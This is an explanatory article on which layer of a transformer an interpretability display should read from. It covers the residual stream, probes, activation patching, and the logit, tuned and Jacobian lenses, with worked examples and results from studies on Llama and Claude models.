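# Which layer of a neural network an interpretability display should draw on

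## Layers, read points and what a display shows

An interpretability display turns some of the numbers inside a neural network into something a person can read, such as a list of likely next words, a short label, a paragraph of description or a coloured picture. A network computes in stages, called layers, and each layer produces new numbers. Whoever builds a display has to choose which layer's numbers to use, and two displays of the same network processing the same input can differ only because of that choice. Most research on the choice concerns transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and other language models.

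### One prompt through a transformer

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser tool that shows beginners the inside of a language model. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has to continue the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model has 80 layers and works with vectors (ordered lists) of 8,192 numbers, according to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

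The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. "Colosseum" makes four tokens here, the last of them "um", so the prompt has ten tokens if each of its six other words is one token. A lookup table, the embedding, then gives each token a vector, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running total that every layer adds to, so a layer can remove earlier content only by adding its opposite.

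Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Only attention moves information between positions, and only from earlier positions to later ones. The vector at "um" can take in information from "The" and from the earlier pieces of "Colosseum", but not from "city". The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a rough division of labour in which attention gathers and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve factual knowledge.

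Both parts add their results to the residual stream. At any one position, layer l performs this update, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives in the same form:

h_l = h_(l-1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h_(l-1) is the residual stream as it enters the layer and h_l the residual stream as it leaves. The two parts work in sequence, so the input to the MLP already includes the attention output of the same layer. Writing the rule out from the first layer onward gives

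h_l = h_0 + (all attention and MLP outputs of layers 1 to l)

where h_0 is the embedding. After layer 53, then, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and 106 added vectors. Anyone who wants only the contribution of layer 53 can subtract h_52 from h_53. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measures the contribution of each layer of Llama 3.1 70B in this way.

The equation leaves out normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size before each part works on it. One more normalization follows the last layer. The unembedding matrix then converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

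probabilities = softmax(W_U × norm(h_L))

W_U is the unembedding matrix and L is the number of layers. At the position of "of", the most probable next token is "Rome". The model predicts a next token at all ten positions, but a chat program uses only the last prediction. To get another token, the program appends "Rome" to the prompt and runs the model again.

Some recent models do not simply add each layer's output to a single residual stream. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a leading open model that widens the residual stream into several parallel streams and mixes them between layers with learned weights. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a design in which each part of a layer takes in a learned, weighted mixture of earlier outputs instead of their sum. Peng, Rai and colleagues point out in *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) that most interpretability methods assume a single stream.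 They trained a small model with four streams, numbered 0 to 3, and found that the streams are not interchangeable. After they set streams 1 and 3 to zero together, restoring stream 3 alone undid 82% of the resulting change in the model's predictions, while restoring stream 1 alone undid 67%. A display for such a model has to specify a stream as well as a layer.

### Read points and depth

A display's read point is the layer, the place within that layer and the token position from which it takes its numbers. The layer determines how much of the computation has already happened. The place matters because the residual stream holds the running total, while an attention output or an MLP output holds a single addition to it. For the Colosseum prompt, 80 layers, ten token positions and these three places give 2,400 vectors, and a ranked list of words shows one of them.

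Position is the coordinate people most easily forget to report, and it can change the readout completely. Lincroft and colleagues pair the Colosseum prompt with one about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the decoded vector at the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, several words before the model has to name a city. A display of the same layer at the word "The" could not show this, because attention never carries information from "Tower" back to earlier words.

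Names in public tools often specify part of the read point. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, offers a set of features for Llama 3.3 70B under the name "50-resid-post", which means that the features are read from the residual stream at layer 50, after the layer has added its outputs. The name omits the token position because the same features apply at every token.

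The same layer number can correspond to different depths in different models. Layer 20 is 63% of the way through the 32-layer version of Llama 3, but 25% through the 80-layer version and 16% through the 126-layer version. Dividing the layer number by the total number of layers gives a percentage that can be compared across models. Neuronpedia's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) demonstrates written descriptions using numbers from layer 53 of Llama 3.3 70B, which is about 66% of the way through its 80 layers.

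The percentage is ambiguous if the layer numbering is. Some authors write h_l for the residual stream leaving layer l, *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* uses it for the stream entering layer l, and much software counts layers from zero. An error of one layer changes the percentage by 1.25 points in an 80-layer model and by 50 points in a two-layer model. Equal percentage depth also doesn't guarantee that two models have made equal progress on a task, so researchers have to measure that progress.

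### Kinds of display

Most displays take one of these forms:

- A ranked list shows the words that best match the vector at one read point, often by way of the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens.
- A grid has layers along one side and token positions along the other, with the top word in each cell and shading for its probability.
- A feature label is a short name for a pattern that is active at the read point.
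- A written description is a passage of ordinary prose that a second language model generates from the vector.
- A heatmap colours the parts of an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, by their relevance to the network's answer.

Feature labels depend on an additional tool. A single number within an activation (the general word for the values at a read point) tends to respond to several unrelated things, so naming the numbers one by one works badly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train to break activations into more meaningful pieces. Its encoder converts an activation h into a much longer list z, in which nearly every entry is zero, and its decoder D rebuilds h from z. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimises the average of

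‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term penalises bad reconstruction, the second penalises activity in z, and λ sets the balance between them. Each entry of z corresponds to a direction in activation space, called a sparse autoencoder feature. A person or a language model reads the texts on which the feature is most active and proposes a name. For instance, a small Gemini model gave feature 929 in Neuronpedia's layer-50 set the label "Anthropic". The training data come from one place within one layer, so the features are specific to that site, and a different site normally needs its own autoencoder.

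Written descriptions also depend on training. Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. *explaining sae features with foreign natural language*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes them as a pair of language models trained together, one to compress a residual stream activation into text and the other to turn the text back into an activation. The text is far easier to read than a list of words, but it can be wrong. Neuronpedia warns users that these models sometimes confabulate.

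### Present, readable and used

When a display shows "Paris" at layer 20, a reader may conclude that the model "has" Paris at that layer. This could mean that the activations contain the information, that a particular decoder can read it there, or that later layers use it. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Presence is the weakest of them, and it is almost guaranteed for anything that follows from the prompt. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that, for almost any weights ordinary training could produce, a standard transformer gives two different prompts different final vectors at the last position. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six models. Their algorithm also recovers the exact prompt from a single layer's activations, provided it has the vectors at every position. So even the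 first few layers hold enough information for a decoder to work out that the Colosseum is in Rome, if the decoder knows enough geography and does the remaining computation itself.

Deeper layers cannot add information about the input, but they are usually easier to read. To illustrate this, Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with the raw bytes of the image file in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). The bytes contain at least as much information, but only the picture would warn someone that a lion is nearby. The paper uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property from the activations of one layer. On ResNet-50, an image network, probes for the object's category were wrong 94% of the time after the first block and 31% of the time after the last.

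Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give readability an exact definition. They begin with a set V of decoders that an observer is able to use. The usable information that X carries about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

where each H_V is the lowest average prediction error, measured in log probability, that any decoder in V can reach, without X in the first term and with X in the second. An encrypted message carries full information about its plain text in the ordinary sense and almost none for a reader who cannot decrypt it. Decryption creates usable information, and so can a layer of a network. On this definition it makes no sense to call a layer readable without naming the decoder.

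The choice of decoder can make a large difference. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) takes activations from an early point in the training of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and decodes them with the unembedding step from a later point. With the activations unchanged, this substitution lowers the average prediction error by 1.50 nats, which raises the typical probability of the correct next token to about four and a half times its earlier value. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that another decoder, the Jacobian lens, produces meaningful words at some earlier layers where the logit lens produces uninterpretable ones.

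Probes and lenses cannot show whether later layers use the information they find. To learn that, researchers have to change the activation, usually by activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines this as overwriting activations in one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. Lincroft and colleagues save the layer-20 vector at "Tower" from the Eiffel Tower prompt and put it in place of the layer-20 vector at "um" in the Colosseum prompt. The model then answers "Paris". Patching that vector was enough to change the answer, so later layers do use information it carries. However, the test covers only one site and one pair of prompts, and the same information may well exist elsewhere.

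The model can also fail to use readable information in its final layer. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on that layer picked out the correct answer in 74% of trials in one test condition, 37 times the rate of chance, although the model had just answered incorrectly in all of these trials. Conversely, later layers may depend on information that never appears among the top words of a logit lens, so a blank or puzzling readout is poor evidence that a layer does nothing relevant.

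*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) studies two-layer transformers trained to close nested brackets in the right order. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could read the nesting depth from the residual stream, and its estimates had a correlation of about 0.67 with the true depth. Removing the directions that the probe relied on did not reduce the models' accuracy on those versions. Blocking a single attention link, from the closing bracket back to the opener it had to match, cut accuracy on long-distance pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a randomly chosen link. On this evidence alone, a display of nesting depth would have accurately shown something the models did not use. However, further interventions in the paper suggest that attention does use the decoded directions to work out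 which bracket to attend to, even though the models can manage without them.

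## The logit lens: decoding an intermediate layer as if it were the last

A transformer normally turns only its final residual stream into scores, called logits, for the tokens in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this same last step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, so that the layer can be read as words. Lincroft and colleagues used it to find "France" and "Paris" at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 70B.

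### The calculation and its assumption

Decoding layer l at one token position takes four steps:

1. Take h_l, the residual stream as it leaves layer l.
2. Apply the model's final normalization.
3. Multiply the result by the unembedding matrix W_U to get the logits.
4. Apply softmax to get probabilities.

In one line:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U × norm(h_l))

Some descriptions, including the one by Barez and colleagues, leave out the normalization. Omitting it changes the probabilities, and can also change the ranking when the normalization has learned weights.

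At the last layer, the logit lens applies the same formula that produces the model's output, so its readout has to match the model's actual prediction. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a study of why telling a model to avoid a word can backfire, checks this match for every prompt, which would catch mistakes such as normalizing twice.

At any earlier layer, the model's real output depends on more than h_l:

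output = softmax(W_U × norm(h_l + everything that later layers add))

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) point out in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens sets that last term to zero. It therefore gives the prediction that would result if the remaining layers added nothing. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) expresses this assumption as a requirement that a concept at layer l already lie along the direction it will have at the output.

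### A worked example

Suppose a model has three layers, a residual stream of two numbers and a vocabulary of three words. The rows of its unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "city", (0.6, 0.8) for "Italy" and (0, 1) for "Rome". The model normalizes a vector by rescaling it to length 5. It then computes each word's logit by multiplying each number in the word's row by the matching number in the normalized vector and adding the products.

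After layer 1 the residual stream is (1, 0). Layer 2 adds (2, 4) and layer 3 adds (−3, 6). The logit lens then gives these readouts:

| After layer | Residual stream | Normalized | "city" | "Italy" | "Rome" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (5, 0) | 87.6% | 11.8% | 0.6% | 0.58 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (3, 4) | 9.0% | 66.5% | 24.5% | 1.20 |
| 3 | (0, 10) | (0, 5) | 0.5% | 26.8% | 72.7% | 0.88 |

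At layer 2, for example, the logits are 3 for "city", 5 for "Italy" and 4 for "Rome". The top word changes at every layer, and only the last row is the model's output. The entropy column, which will be useful later, measures how evenly the probability is spread.

Suppose the network stores its layer-2 vector a quarter-turn clockwise, as (4, −3) instead of (3, 4). Layer 2 then adds (3, −3), and layer 3 adds (−4, 13). The final vector is still (0, 10), so the model still answers "Rome" with a probability of 72.7%. But the logits at layer 2 are now 4, 0 and −3, and the lens gives "city" a probability of 98%. The information is intact, because anyone who knew about the rotation could turn the vector back and read "Italy". The lens also gives this wrong answer a higher probability than it gives any of the right ones, so a high probability doesn't show that the lens suits a layer.

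### GPT-2 and the models after it

*interpreting GPT*, a 2020 LessWrong post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens. Its examples come from the largest version of GPT-2, which has 48 layers and a residual stream of 1,600 numbers. In the earliest layers, the top words were sometimes nonsense, such as "Garland", and sometimes shallow guesses with the right part of speech. By the middle layers, they often included a fairly good guess, which later layers refined.

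The test text was the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. After "an aut", the readout was "oreceptor" at an intermediate layer before it changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the readout changed from "million" to a comma, although the right word was "billion". The lens could therefore show wrong predictions forming as well as right ones. It almost never showed the input token, which surprised nostalgebraist, who had expected early layers to resemble the input and late layers the output.

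The post also gives two reasons why the method works, even though a network could rotate its vectors at every layer, as in the example above, and compute exactly the same thing. First, each layer adds to the residual stream, so the existing coordinates stay the same by default. Second, training usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A single change of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while ten changes of size 0.1 add only 0.1 in total. These tendencies do not guarantee that every model keeps the same coordinates throughout.

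The logit lens worked less well on some other models. Belrose and colleagues recount that nostalgebraist could not extract useful information from the GPT-Neo family in 2021, and that keeping the model's last layer as part of the decoder helped only partly. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the readouts made no sense before layer 21, about two-thirds of the way through. On BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers, the opposite of what happened in GPT-2. A reader who took a grid of these readouts for a record of developing predictions would misread most of it.

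### Why early layers produce noise or common words

The most general cause is that the coordinates change with depth. Belrose and colleagues compared how the numbers in the residual stream vary together at different layers of Pythia 12B, and found that the patterns differ more between layers that are farther apart. The pattern often changes sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the lens uses. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) reports that, in another model, decoding accuracy in the middle layers was between 0.05 and 0.08 with the raw unembedding matrix and between 0.30 and 0.36 after a learned linear correction.

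Later layers may also add roughly the same vector whatever the input. The lens leaves this vector out, and the omission can push every readout towards the same words. Belrose and colleagues tested for this bias by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once with the lens and once at the final layer. An unbiased lens would give the same averages even if its individual predictions were poor. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the averages were 4 to 5 bits apart at most layers. For comparison, the outputs of two models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differed by 0.0068 bits on the same measure.

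A bias of that size affects how to read a whole row of a grid. If a word's probability is always too low at layer 10 and always rises later, a reader can learn little about a particular prompt from seeing it rise there. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the sequence of readouts does not behave like a belief that changes in response to evidence.

A different problem is that normalization discards the vector's size. In the worked example, the vector after layer 1 has length 1, and the next layer adds a vector more than four times as long. Normalization hides this difference, so the readout gives 87.6% probability to a word that the next layer easily displaces. Real models also have a few coordinates with extremely large values. Normalization divides every coordinate by the vector's overall size, so these few can shrink all the others. In Pythia 12B, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate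 the statistics of the residual stream from then on.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that a learned offset at the end of the final normalization in GPT-2 and BERT helps push their predictions towards common words. In GPT-2 small, removing the offset raised the mismatch between the model's average predictions and real word frequencies from 0.14 to 0.83. A logit lens that includes the offset adds the same push at every layer, however little the layer has computed. The logit lens in nostalgebraist's post left out this offset, and Llama models don't have one.

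*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the raw logit lens's top tokens in early layers came from outside the thousand most frequent, even though such a push would be expected to produce words like "the". In Pythia-6.9B, the lens also gave common tokens far less probability than the final layer did. The researchers think the lens decodes these layers so badly that the top token is close to arbitrary, and an arbitrary token is usually rare because most of the vocabulary is. Common words did dominate when they used the tuned lens, which adds a fitted correction. The two findings can both be right, since Kobayashi and colleagues saw the effect of the offset shrink in larger models. In GPT-2 XL, the mismatch rose only from 0.14 to 0.17. So neither a rare fragment nor a common word at an early layer is a reliable sign of what the model is doing there.

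A model's bias toward one word can also look like perception. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) applies the lens to a language model with an image adapter and compares the scores of "dog" and "cat" at individual patches of photographs. In six pictures that contained cats and no dogs, "dog" beat "cat" on the cats' own patches until about layer 45, so a display that showed only the dog pictures would have looked far more accurate than it was. The paper subtracts these false wins from the wins on real dogs, but even after this correction, the logit lens was weak and unstable before about layer 50.

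### Top word, probability, rank and entropy

A cell in a grid has room for a word and perhaps one number, and the choice of number can change what a reader concludes. At layer 2 of the worked example, the top word is "Italy", so a reader may conclude that the model has identified the country but not yet the city. The probability of "Rome" has risen from 0.6% to 24.5%, which suggests that the model is moving toward the city, and "Rome" already ranks second. Entropy is lowest at layer 1, where the top word is wrong, and highest at layer 2, so a display of entropy would show layer 2 as the least certain of the three layers.

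*interpreting GPT* has the same problem with real data. Its first plots print the top word in each cell and colour the cell by that word's logit. A second set shows the rank of the word the model finally outputs. In most cases this word was already near the top by the middle layers, even where the first plots still printed a different word.

Probability is especially uninformative when it is small. A word could climb from 50,000th place in the vocabulary to 20th with its probability still under 1%. *Semantic Gravity Wells* follows the probability of a forbidden word through a 28-layer model, finds it near zero for the first 22 layers, and takes this to mean that the model has not yet activated the word. The flat curve shows only that the word is not close to being the output. A plot of rank would be needed to show whether the word was climbing.

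Many researchers compare only the words that could be answers. In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that end mid-sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the missing word is one of 14 family relations. They tested whether each layer ranked the right relation above the rest of the vocabulary and, separately, whether it ranked it above the other 13 relations. In the second test, one relation always ranks first, even at a layer where all 14 have negligible probability, so it helps that they also report the 14 words' total probability. This total became very high at around two-thirds of the depth in every model they tested.

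The entropy of these readouts fell at first and then rose in the last layers. The researchers suggest that the final layers may be spreading out the probabilities to make them better calibrated. A reader who saw only the entropy might conclude instead that the model had become less certain of its answer.

The word and the colour in a heatmap cell can refer to different things. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) studies a model that listens and talks at the same time. The paper's heatmaps print each layer's top word but colour each cell by the probability of the token that the model eventually produces. While a user was saying "pros and cons", intermediate layers decoded "con" and "cons" at the word "and". Those cells showed a prediction of the user's next word, coloured by the probability of a token in the model's own speech.

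These numbers work best when the answer is a single token. Lincroft and colleagues note that a prompt ending at a sentence boundary yields punctuation, that an answer of several tokens yields a fragment, and that a trailing space can change the prediction. Newer tokenizers, such as Llama 3's, also make Hindi readouts illegible by splitting Devanagari letters into bytes. Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) used the older Llama-2-13B for the illustrations in *The Latin Substrate* because its tokenizer keeps these letters whole.

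### How recent papers limit its use

Researchers still use the raw lens widely in 2026, mostly on later layers. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes its output as highly informative in the final third of a network and often gibberish in the early layers. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), models judge news stories by answering A or B, but the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word instead of either letter. The paper therefore bases its conclusions on the upper layers.

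Gurgurov and colleagues asked models to copy words from one script into another, for example the word for "tiger" from Malayalam into Devanagari. Before the Devanagari letters appeared, the lens showed pieces of the word in the Latin alphabet, "ka", "adu" and "va". To measure how common this is, they calculated the share of generation steps at which such a piece had a probability above 0.1, using only the last ten layers. They say they left out earlier layers because the lens is poorly calibrated at early layers, and they chose the last ten because the Latin pieces were legible there in examples.

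That is a sensible precaution, but it means the count can show only that Latin pieces are common near the end of the network, not where they first arise. The last ten layers also make up 31% of Llama-3.1-8B but only 12.5% of Llama-3.1-70B, so the two models' results cover different ranges of depth.

Lincroft and colleagues use the raw lens despite these problems because a correction has to be fitted to each model, while the raw lens works on any model their server offers. The raw lens also uses the same matrix as the model's real output, which makes it easier to explain to beginners. They accept its lower fidelity and state its limits next to the readouts. Curth and colleagues prefer the raw lens because they want to know how close each layer is to a state that the model could output directly. A correction that predicts the effect of the later layers would obscure this.

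### What a readable word leaves open

The logit lens can show the correct word at an intermediate layer even when the model outputs a different one. Curth and colleagues tested Phi-4-Reasoning on family stories that require ten steps of reasoning. The lens gave the right relation in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank line of underscores. The researchers suspect that the model expects a chat format, which they did not use. A display of the intermediate layers alone would have made the model look up to five times as accurate as it was.

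A readable word is also not necessarily a step towards the answer. Gurgurov and colleagues treat their Latin-alphabet readouts as a sign of what can be decoded, and use interventions to test causes. When they replaced the outputs of five attention heads throughout generation, Llama-3.1-8B switched from Latin letters to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts, which is strong evidence that these heads control the choice of script. This experiment doesn't show whether the model needs "ka", "adu" and "va" to spell the word for "tiger". Testing that would require removing those pieces during the task and seeing whether the spelling fails.

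The opposite mistake is to treat an unreadable layer as empty. Nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that contained the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated it up to "say". The model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low in the lens's output until the very last layers. The model must have kept the information in a form the lens could not decode. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* reports a similar gap when a model has to get from "best" to "worst". With the raw lens, the relevant activity appears only at layers 9 to 11, and everything earlier looks like noise. A learned correction makes it visible six layers sooner and shows that the model uses those earlier layers to compute that the answer should be a superlative and an opposite.

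## Tuned and Jacobian lenses: how the decoder changes what a layer shows

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it were the last. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens first multiply the layer's vector by a matrix specific to that layer, then decode the result in the same way. The two lenses obtain this matrix differently, which can determine whether a display shows a step in the model's reasoning or its eventual answer.

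### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues designed the tuned lens to correct the logit lens's bias and its poor results on many models. It decodes layer l as follows:

tuned lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U × norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l can rotate and stretch the vector to correct for coordinates that change with depth. The vector b_l is the same for every input and makes up for what the later layers add on average.

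To find A_l and b_l, the researchers run ordinary text through the model, whose own weights stay fixed. They then minimise the KL divergence, which measures how far the lens's prediction q is from the model's final prediction p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary and is zero only if the two predictions are identical. Because the target is the model's own prediction, learning facts that the model hasn't learned does not help the lens reduce the sum. Training starts from the logit lens, with A_l as the identity matrix (which leaves a vector unchanged) and b_l as zero, and runs for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

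The tuned lens's predictions were much closer to the model's output than the logit lens's, and much less biased. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens gave plausible predictions at layers where the logit lens produced nonsense. The directions that most affected the tuned lens's output also tended to have a large effect on the model's output, so the lens was not relying mainly on patterns that the model doesn't use.

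Fitting the maps takes some work, but people can often reuse them. A map trained for one layer usually works on nearby layers with a modest loss of accuracy. Maps trained on the base model LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made from it, and on chat data they did about as well as maps trained on Vicuna itself. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) extends the method to a larger model, fitting tuned lenses at six places in every layer of Llama 3.3 70B, for a total of 482 read points including the embedding and the final normalization.

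### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It uses a derivative instead of a trained prediction. This derivative is the Jacobian matrix, a table of numbers that describes how a very small change in the vector at layer l would change the final residual stream. The entry in row i and column j is the change in number i of the final vector per unit of change in number j of the layer l vector.

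A change at position t can affect the final vectors at that position and at every later position t′. The method averages over all of these, and over many prompts:

J_l = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_l(t), over prompts and positions with t′ ≥ t

jacobian lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U × norm(J_l h_l))

Including later positions lets the lens pick up words that the model may output several tokens later. Averaging over prompts emphasises what a direction generally leads the model to output, rather than how the model uses it in one particular context. If J_l is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens. The formula has no counterpart to b_l.

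For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the researchers averaged over a thousand passages of 128 tokens. They measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise to the readouts. A lens made from only ten passages already found hidden concepts better than the other two lenses did. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, reports replicating many of the findings with 25 passages on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. On a model with 397 billion parameters, fitting a lens on four passages took about an hour on eight data-centre chips.

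### Three words from one vector

The two-number example from the previous section shows how far the lenses can differ. In its second version, the network stores the layer-2 vector a quarter-turn clockwise, as (4, −3) instead of (3, 4). Suppose that layer 3 always turns the vector back and then adds (−3, 6). With R for the turn back,

h_3 = R h_2 + (−3, 6) = (3, 4) + (−3, 6) = (0, 10)

The derivative of h_3 with respect to h_2 is R, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The Jacobian lens therefore decodes R h_2, which is (3, 4). The tuned lens can match the model's output perfectly by learning R as its matrix and (−3, 6) as its constant, so it decodes (0, 10).

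| Lens | Vector it decodes | Top word | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (4, −3) | "city" | 98% |
| Jacobian lens | (3, 4) | "Italy" | 66.5% |
| Tuned lens | (0, 10) | "Rome" | 72.7% |

The tuned lens is better here for forecasting the output, while the Jacobian lens is better for finding out what layer 2 had computed. Real layers don't add the same vector on every prompt, but a trained map can exploit looser regularities. If prompts that produce "Italy" at layer 2 usually end in "Rome", training favors a map that turns "Italy" into "Rome". *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* explains the contrast similarly, saying that a regression includes associations that later layers have yet to compute, whereas a derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation.

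Researchers disagree about how sharp this contrast is. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that if activations followed a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, J_l would equal the slope of the best linear fit from h_l to the average of the final vectors at the present and later positions. The Jacobian lens would then be a kind of regression without a constant term. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, since a few values are vastly larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues find on Qwen3-8B that the errors from non-Gaussian activations and from nonlinearity grow with distance from the output, and they offer this growth as the reason the lens fails in early layers.

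Ostrow and colleagues instead describe which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length 1,

size of J_l v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the effect that a small change along v has on the final vectors. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1 and measure how consistent the effect is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across prompts (ρ_c). If a direction has strong effects that differ from prompt to prompt, those effects nearly cancel out. The lens should therefore be good at showing information such as a document's topic, which steadily influences later words, and worse at showing information whose role depends on the context. On four open models, the lens's leading directions scored higher than random directions on all three factors.

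### The comparison on Claude Sonnet 4.5

One of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts leads to the answer "red" by way of Mars. The Jacobian lens shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increases. The logit lens also shows "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58% depth it produces fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% depth onward.

A reader of the tuned lens's grid could conclude that the model had found the answer by 38% depth and that Mars played no part. The researchers think the tuned lens detects what kind of word is coming and then outputs the most likely word of that kind. If so, it could show "red" before the model has identified the planet. "Mars" appears further down the tuned lens's list at some layers, so showing the top ten words would be less misleading than showing only the top word.

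To compare the lenses more systematically, the researchers assembled six sets of prompts covering multi-step facts, associations, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, poetry and misspelled words. Each prompt requires a known intermediate concept that is a single token and appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The pass@k score is the share of these concepts that a lens ranks among its top k words in at least one layer. The researchers combined the scores for different values of k into one number, which is 1 if a lens always ranks the concept first.

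The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, beating the logit lens modestly on multi-step facts and associations and substantially on the rest. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry, where the next token at the chosen position was only a full stop or a line break. Since pass@k counts a success at any layer, these scores don't measure how often a display of one fixed layer would have shown the concept.

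Each lens associates every token with a direction in the residual stream. A further test removed the activations' component along the direction for the hidden concept. On multi-step facts, this changed the model's output about twice as much with the Jacobian lens's direction as with either of the other lenses' directions. Part of this advantage is expected, because the Jacobian lens is defined by effects on the output.

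The swap test is more demanding. It swaps the activation's components along two concepts' directions, and it succeeds only if the model then gives the answer that fits the new concept. Swaps along the Jacobian lens's directions succeeded substantially more often than the others in models of three sizes. Results varied by subject in a separate experiment with the Jacobian lens alone, where swaps at normal strength redirected 42 of 48 answers about countries but none of 48 about numbers.

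The ranking changes when the test is agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens is best at every depth, as its training would suggest, and the Jacobian lens is worst, behind the logit lens through most of the network. Choosing a lens by this measure would therefore favor the tuned lens, which did worst at finding intermediate concepts.

### Where the lenses agree

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses with one another at each depth. They measured how closely the lenses' directions for the same token align and how often their top words match. The results fall into four ranges:

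| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agreement between the lenses | Readouts |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Almost no matching top words for any pair | Not meaningful with any of the three |
| About 38–58% | Jacobian and logit directions become more similar, but their top words rarely match | Jacobian lens starts to show intermediate concepts; logit lens mostly does not |
| About 62–92% | Jacobian and logit readouts converge; tuned lens stays apart | Jacobian and logit lenses show intermediate concepts; tuned lens shows the likely output |
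| Last few layers | All three converge | The next token |

In the first range, the tuned lens and the logit lens have nearly the same directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9 (1 means identical), but their readouts differ greatly. This difference almost vanished when the researchers removed the constant b_l from the tuned lens. The matrix A_l therefore had almost no effect, and the tuned lens's better predictions at these layers came from the constant. Since b_l is the same for every prompt, the improvement contains no information about the input. A constant that makes "the" and the comma more likely would improve the average prediction on almost any English text.

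This would explain why Gupta and colleagues found that common words dominate the tuned lens's readouts in early layers. A designer who switches from the logit lens to the tuned lens because the early rows of a grid look like noise may get more plausible words there without learning anything more about the prompt. A different matrix might still decode these layers. In the original recipe, A_l starts as the identity matrix and could stay close to it just because the constant is easier to learn.

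### Tests on open models

Anyone can try the Jacobian lens on open models through Neuronpedia's online demonstration, *Jacobian Lens*. In its main example, a Qwen model must give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and "spiders" appears at the top of the readout before the model answers. A hand-picked example provides little evidence of how reliable the method is, but several groups have run larger tests.

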